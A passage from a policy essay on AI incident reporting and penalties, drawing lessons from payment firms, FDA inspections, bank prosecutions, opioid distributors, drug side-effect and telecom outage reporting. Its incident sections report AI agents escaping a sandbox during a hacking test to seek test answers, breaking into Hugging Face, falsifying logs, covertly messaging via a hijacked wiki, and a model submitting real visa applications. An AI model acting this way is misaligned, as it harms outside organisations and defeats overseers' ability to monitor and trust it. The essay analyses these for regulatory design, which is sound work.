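A fine does little after such a failure, because the company no longer has the money and anything the state collects may reduce what is left for customers. These customers waited an average of 2.3 years to get their money back, and the FCA expects its new rules to cut that to 1.3 years, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

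The rules in the FCA's *PS25/12* took effect on 7 May 2026 and are meant to reveal a shortfall while the company can still fill it. Companies must check daily that they have set aside enough money, report to the FCA monthly and have an outside auditor examine their arrangements every year, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Intros Protections for Customers When Payment Firms Fail*. The FCA had admitted that it had little current data on these funds, and Ocorian, a compliance consultancy, says the FCA planned to use the monthly reports to decide where to look. Forvis Mazars' *FCA unveils changes to safeguarding rules for payment services and e-money firms* reports that the FCA also proposed making one person at each company responsible for customers' money.

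The smallest payment institutions can choose whether to follow the rules on customers' money. Opting out saves them the cost of an audit, but their customers could lose everything they paid in.

### Foreign drug factories

The FDA has to supervise more than 4,800 drug factories that supply the American market, 58% of them abroad in October 2022, according to GAO's *Drug Safety*. Its inspections fell from 1,671 in fiscal year 2019 to 1,065 in 2023, DCAT Value Chain Insights reports in *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections*. Spread evenly, these would have reached each factory about every three years at the 2019 rate and every four and a half at the 2023 rate. In practice, some factories had never been inspected or had gone more than five years without an inspection, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes.

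The pandemic started the decline. The FDA made three foreign inspections between March and October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years, according to Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program*. The GAO found that recovery was slow because inspectors left faster than the FDA could replace them, and many of those who remained were inexperienced. The FDA avoids some inspections by relying on reports from foreign regulators it trusts. A small country could use the same method to supervise foreign AI developers.

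Even frequent inspections may find little if the factory can prepare for them. The FDA has generally announced foreign visits in advance, and its inspectors may depend on the factory for a translator. In January 2025, the FDA was still evaluating a trial of unannounced visits, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*.

The FDA can stop a foreign factory's products at the border, so it does not have to collect a fine abroad. That power is hard to use against a supplier that patients cannot do without. In late 2022, inspectors found bags of shredded records, some doused with acid, at a factory owned by the Indian company Intas. The factory made about half of America's supply of cisplatin, a common cancer drug. Intas halted production, and by spring 2023 American hospitals were rationing the drug. If ten suppliers had each made an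 equal share, the FDA could have stopped any one of them with far less harm to patients.

### Banks that prosecutors hesitated to charge

American prosecutors faced the same difficulty with HSBC. Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank, which had failed to monitor hundreds of billions of dollars in transfers. In December 2012, HSBC admitted its failures and agreed to the $1.9 billion settlement, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit. Prosecutors suspended the criminal charges against the bank, dropped them five years later, and charged no HSBC executives.

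HSBC could have lost its American banking licence if it had been convicted of a crime. In 2016, Republican staff of a House committee published internal documents showing that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had wanted to prosecute the bank, but their superiors had not. The British finance minister, George Osborne, had warned American authorities that charges against HSBC might destabilise the financial system. Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate in 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, though he later said that no bank was above the law.

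Prosecutors also remembered Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron. It had to stop auditing listed companies and collapsed, and tens of thousands of employees lost their jobs. Since then, most large companies have had only four major auditors to choose from. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In a market of five equally sized AI developers, closing one would raise the concentration index from 2,000 to 2,500, even if its customers spread evenly over the other four.

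Authorities have imposed penalties that fall between a fine and closure. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, it paid about $3 billion, and a regulator also capped the assets of its American retail banks. Customers kept their accounts, but those banks could not grow beyond the cap. An AI authority could bar a developer from releasing new models or accepting new customers, while hospitals that relied on its existing models kept using them. By contrast, the June 2026 order against Anthropic led the company to cut off every user of two models.

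### The opioid distributors

Three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, distribute about nine-tenths of the medicines sold in the United States. To handle opioid painkillers, each had to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), report its sales and alert the agency to suspicious orders. The DEA still did not stop excessive deliveries quickly, which suggests that having few, well-known operators is not enough for accountability.

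Between 2006 and 2012, manufacturers and distributors supplied American pharmacies with about 76 billion pills of the two most common opioids. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly 9 million in two years. The distributor McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. Over the next five years, its Colorado warehouse filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious. In 2017 McKesson paid another $150 million, less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue, for similar failures, and the DEA suspended its right to ship controlled drugs from several warehouses.

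The companies replied that they were filling orders from licensed pharmacies for drugs that doctors had prescribed, and that the DEA limited how much manufacturers could produce. The DEA also had the sales reports and could have acted on them sooner. In 2016, after industry lobbying, Congress made it harder for the agency to suspend a distributor immediately. The three companies agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years in a settlement that took effect in 2022, a decade after pill sales peaked.

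Identifying the distributors was therefore easier than penalizing them effectively. The DEA failed to use its information to penalize them promptly, and the early penalties were too small to change how the companies worked.

### Penalties in AI laws

The American laws on large AI developers have similarly small penalties. From January 2027, New York can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information, according to the section published by the New York State Senate. The developer must still pay its share of the regulator's costs and may face other penalties under the same law. The daily fine adds up to $365,000 a year, at most 0.07% of revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. For violations of its safety duties, the law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53 allows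 up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Largest fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not registering in New York | $365,000 a year | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| One violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
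| One repeat violation of New York's safety duties | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Breach of the EU's rules for general-purpose models | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | at least 3% | 3% |

New York's fine of $1,000 a day is high enough to make large developers file, unless they have something to hide. Filing costs very little, and the state already knows which companies are large developers, so it will almost certainly notice if one does not file. But an investor who wants to conceal a 10% stake in a private developer might be willing to pay $365,000 a year.

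Fixed fines for safety breaches can be too small to deter a very large developer. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and a new model would bring in a tenth of that. Delaying the release by a month for more tests would cost it about $417 million in revenue. If the chance of punishment for skipping the tests is 50%, the penalty has to exceed roughly $830 million to deter it. The EU's maximum fine is high enough, at $1.5 billion for this developer, and it rises as the company grows because it is a percentage of turnover. A fixed fine of $1 million or $3 million would barely affect the decision.

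The EU's alternative maximum fine of €15 million does little to deter a small developer with €1 million in assets. Regulators would need one of the remedies for operators that cannot pay, such as an order to withdraw the model, which the EU can also issue.

A high maximum penalty does not help if nobody can agree on whether a breach occurred, and a developer that writes its own rules can make a breach harder to prove by writing them vaguely. In February 2026, the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework seemed to require special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model. OpenAI replied that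 these were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of the EU's power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models is a case involving two very large and easily identified developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, and a Claude model's attacks on three outside organisations during Anthropic's tests. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained this power on 2 August.

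Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisations.

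As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. It was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and some lawyers doubt that it does. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. The Act may require such an assessment even when the research itself is exempt. If that argument fails, the Act allows no fine for these incidents, even though the authority knows who was responsible and both companies have admitted what happened.

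## Do mandatory incident reports bring incidents to light?

Inspections are expensive for an authority, and laws that require incident reports shift much of the work of detecting failures to the operator, which has the logs and often notices first. But the report may also become the first evidence against the operator, which gives it a reason to keep quiet or to decide that the event did not have to be reported.

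### Choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries where failures can be deadly, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. It distinguishes seven choices in designing such a system: its goal, who reports to whom, which type of incident counts, how close an incident must come to harm, whether the law requires a report, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next.

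Much depends on how close to harm an event must come before it has to be reported. In the example of the clinic with the dosing chatbot, an outdated leaflet in the chatbot's files is what Wei and Heim call a hazard. It becomes a situation once patients start asking about the drug, and a near miss if the chatbot doubles a dose but a pharmacist notices. If the patient takes the dose and bleeds, it is a harm event. A system that collects only harm events misses the earlier warnings, but requiring a report for every hazard may produce more reports than anyone can read.

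The goal matters because learning from mistakes and punishing them require different designs. Pilots might hide their errors from the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. The agency therefore had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing what it learns, and a pilot who reports within ten days usually escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation. In the published version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) call this system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad.

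A reporting system also works better if several people can report the same event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities learn of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, although reporting is voluntary. Pilots, mechanics and airport staff can each notice a dead bird or a dented wing. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. AI incidents also leave evidence with several parties, such as a clinic that uses an AI model, the model's host and its developer, but so far the law usually requires only the developer to report.

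### What AI developers have to report

As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. New York and Illinois will also require them from 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so developers cannot delay a report by prolonging their investigation. Illinois has the same deadline and test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and its attorney general receives a copy of each report.

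Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others turns this requirement into deadlines.

| Law | Who has to report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | Start |
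|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | January 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious security breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

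The FRONTIER Act would override the state rules, but Congress has been slow with AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California and Illinois recognise four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
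- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last of these covers a near miss. The EU's code has a lower threshold, because a serious security breach must be reported even if nobody is hurt. It also requires more follow-up. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it.

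None of these duties applies to the clinic or to a company that only hosts a model. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models, but does not require it. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review reports from frontier developers, but it only "may" review those from the public.

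### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, when its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public therefore learned of the incident first from Hugging Face, the victim, and then from OpenAI, which chose to disclose its role.

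At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, which rules out two of the law's four kinds of incident, and no one has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closer to fitting, because outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. That rule has an exception for tests, which KQED reads as covering what OpenAI was doing. This reading is debatable, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Even if the exception does not apply, the state would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

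*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before choosing stricter rules. Yet the law gave California no right to a report on one of the most informative incidents of the year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident.

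It is also hard to tell whether developers report the incidents that do qualify. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 and must be anonymous and aggregated. With so few frontier developers, almost any useful detail could reveal which company was involved. A summary of incidents at thousands of operators could include much more detail without identifying any of them.

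A report's usefulness also depends on the investigation that follows. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of its agents' actions, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. In American aviation, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot punish airlines.

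### Agents on a German wiki

Another incident that year came to light through outside researchers, despite the EU's lower threshold. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a spokesperson would not say when it arrived. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

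It is unclear which deadline applied, because none of the code's categories obviously fits an incident in which the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. According to The Next Web, the duties in Article 55 begin when a developer puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. A developer's most dangerous incidents could therefore involve models that the reporting duty does not yet cover.

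A register of developers would not have helped in either case. The laws failed because their definitions were too narrow and because they depend on the developer to notice and admit a problem. Hugging Face did have trouble finding out whose agents had attacked it, and it might have found out sooner if each agent had carried an identifier. But agents that escape from a test may not carry one.

### Attempts to close the gaps

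In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the wiki incident, where the agents took no confidential information.

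On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Two months later, the agencies recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not adopted these recommendations.

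The federal government has started to ask for incident reports without a law requiring them. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, connects this to an admission by Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to practise filling in a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government what had happened.

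OpenAI also began to publish reports voluntarily. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September, came with six accounts of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. One disclosure can prompt others. After the Hugging Face case, developers looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In 2026 the public learned far more from victims, researchers and volunteers than from mandatory reports. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to leave out and can stop when attention fades.

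All these changes concern large developers. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that open-weight models and agents need independent incident reporting just as urgently. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. The operator of such a model may be tiny, but medicine, banking and telecoms have long collected reports from small organisations as well as large ones.

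### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators depend on reports because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 100 people has about a 1% chance of seeing a case. If a million people take the drug, there will be about 100 cases, and a regulator that collects them can see a pattern that no single doctor could. A flaw in a model used by a thousand clinics would appear in much the same way, as occasional odd answers scattered across the clinics.

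Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in a 2006 article, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*. The studies compared official reports with the reactions researchers found by other means, such as searching patients' records. In the median study, 94% of reactions were missing from the official reports. At that rate, the regulator would learn of six of the 100 cases in the example.

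A legal duty to report helps less than one might expect. Swedish law required doctors to report serious drug reactions, yet when Martin Bäckström and colleagues searched hospital records for a 2004 study, 86% of the reactions they found had gone unreported. In a 2009 review, Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues examined why health professionals don't report. The belief that only severe reactions need a report appeared in nearly all the studies they covered. Most studies also listed a lack of time or interest, and a fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. Few of these doctors had anything to hide, so heavier fines would not have addressed the main problem. An AI operator that finds its chatbot's answer merely strange could easily stay silent too.

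Six reports may still be enough if the reaction is otherwise very rare. They are nearly useless for something as common as a heart attack, because a doctor has little reason to blame the drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomised trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA has since built Sentinel, which searches the insurance and medical records of millions of patients, to check suspicions without waiting for more reports.

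The American system requires much less of small reporters than of companies. A doctor or patient can choose to fill in a short form. The manufacturer must investigate the reports it receives and tell the FDA within 15 days about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Similarly, the clinic could send a short report to its AI developer, which has the staff to investigate it. The EU's code of practice takes a small step in this direction by requiring signatories to tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report an incident.

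### Suspicious bank transactions

American banks report far more suspicious transactions than anyone can investigate. When they suspect that a transaction involves money laundering or another crime, they file a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million. The Treasury office that collects these reports has around 300 employees, so there were more than 15,000 reports per employee.

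Banks have good reasons to file a report when in doubt. A bank that misses a criminal may face an enormous fine, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. The law also protects banks from lawsuits over what they report and forbids them to tell the customer. In his 2011 article *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts argues that if fines for failing to report are too high, banks report so much that the authorities can no longer pick out the important cases.

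The same could happen with AI. Suppose operators have 100 dangerous failures a year and the authority can investigate 1,000 reports. If operators file 2,000 reports that include 90 of the failures, investigators who choose reports at random will find about 45. If fear of fines leads operators to file 20,000 reports that include 99 of the failures, the same staff will find about five. Software that ranks the reports can do better than random selection, but it has many more reports to sort.

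Estimates of how useful the bank reports are vary with who conducts the survey. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4% of its reports. That figure understates their use, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. The GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, and more than 72% of their staff said they had used such reports or similar bank filings in investigations. Investigators often search the database for someone they already suspect. The reports are more useful for looking up past activity than for alerting investigators to new problems, so a similar system would be of limited help with an AI failure that is still harming people.

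Small banks have to report suspicious transactions under the same rules as large ones. The GAO found that complying with the anti-money-laundering rules as a whole cost the smallest banks it studied about 2% of their operating expenses, and the largest less than 1%. The main reporting threshold for banks was set at $5,000 in 1996 and stayed there for decades while prices roughly doubled, so it gradually covered smaller transactions in real terms.

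### Telephone outages

Telecoms companies need much less judgement to decide whether to report an incident. Under rules the FCC adopted in 2004, a telephone company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the outage's length in minutes. Traditional carriers have two hours from discovering the outage to notify the FCC, three days to send an initial report and 30 days to send a final one.

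This formula spares small companies without exempting them. An outage that hits 30,000 customers must be reported after 30 minutes. A company with 5,000 customers has to report an outage that hits all of them only after three hours (5,000 × 180 = 900,000). The company can work out whether it must report without a lawyer, and it cannot easily claim afterwards that the outage was not serious enough. The formula avoids the kind of dispute that OpenAI and California could have over whether a test was "designed" to provoke deception.

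The FCC keeps the reports confidential, partly because they could show an attacker where networks are weak, so customers cannot use them to compare companies. Since 2022, state agencies have been able to apply for access if they protect the information. The FCC can also publish its own findings when an outage is serious enough. In February 2024, AT&T's mobile network failed for at least 12 hours, blocking more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. Five months later, the FCC published an investigation that found AT&T had put misconfigured equipment into service without the peer review its own procedures required. Publishing this let other carriers check whether they were making the same mistake.

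Millions of people noticed that outage, so the FCC probably would have learned about it without a report. Outages are easy to count because a telephone either works or does not. Cases of a chatbot giving bad advice are harder to count because the chatbot appears to be working normally.

### Reports from small AI operators

An AI authority could combine a numeric trigger with a few kinds of events that operators must always report. Operators might have to report any death or hospital admission that their system may have contributed to, any unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, and any fault that gave dangerous answers to more than, say, 1,000 people. The doubled dose at the clinic would count if the patient was admitted to hospital. A break-in would count even if it happened during a test with an unreleased model, and the agents' use of the German wiki would count if they had no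 permission to use it.

Operators also need a reason to report incidents they could hide. Suppose an operator pays $100,000 if it reports an incident promptly, and $1 million if it conceals one that later comes out. If it cares only about money, it will report when the chance of discovery is above 10%. For honest mistakes, the authority could waive the smaller penalty, as American aviation regulators do for pilots, though victims should still be able to sue. An operator would then gain from reporting even when discovery is unlikely.

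The chance of discovery depends on other sources, such as hospitals, hosts, customers, employees and outside researchers. Comparing these sources also shows how much everyone has missed. Suppose operators report 60 incidents in a year, hospitals report 50, and 10 appear on both lists. Operators have then reported a fifth of the incidents that hospitals know about. If they report other incidents at the same rate, the true total is

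60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300

The two lists together contain 100 different incidents, so another 200 remain unknown. Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so the real total is probably higher. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. An authority that only receives reports from developers cannot use the method, because it has no second list to compare them with.

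The authority would need only a small staff to read the reports. If 20,000 operators each filed one report every two years, it would receive 10,000 a year. Spending an hour on each would take about six full-time employees. Another twelve could carry out 50 thorough investigations a year, at 400 hours each, and publish their findings so that other operators could fix the same fault.
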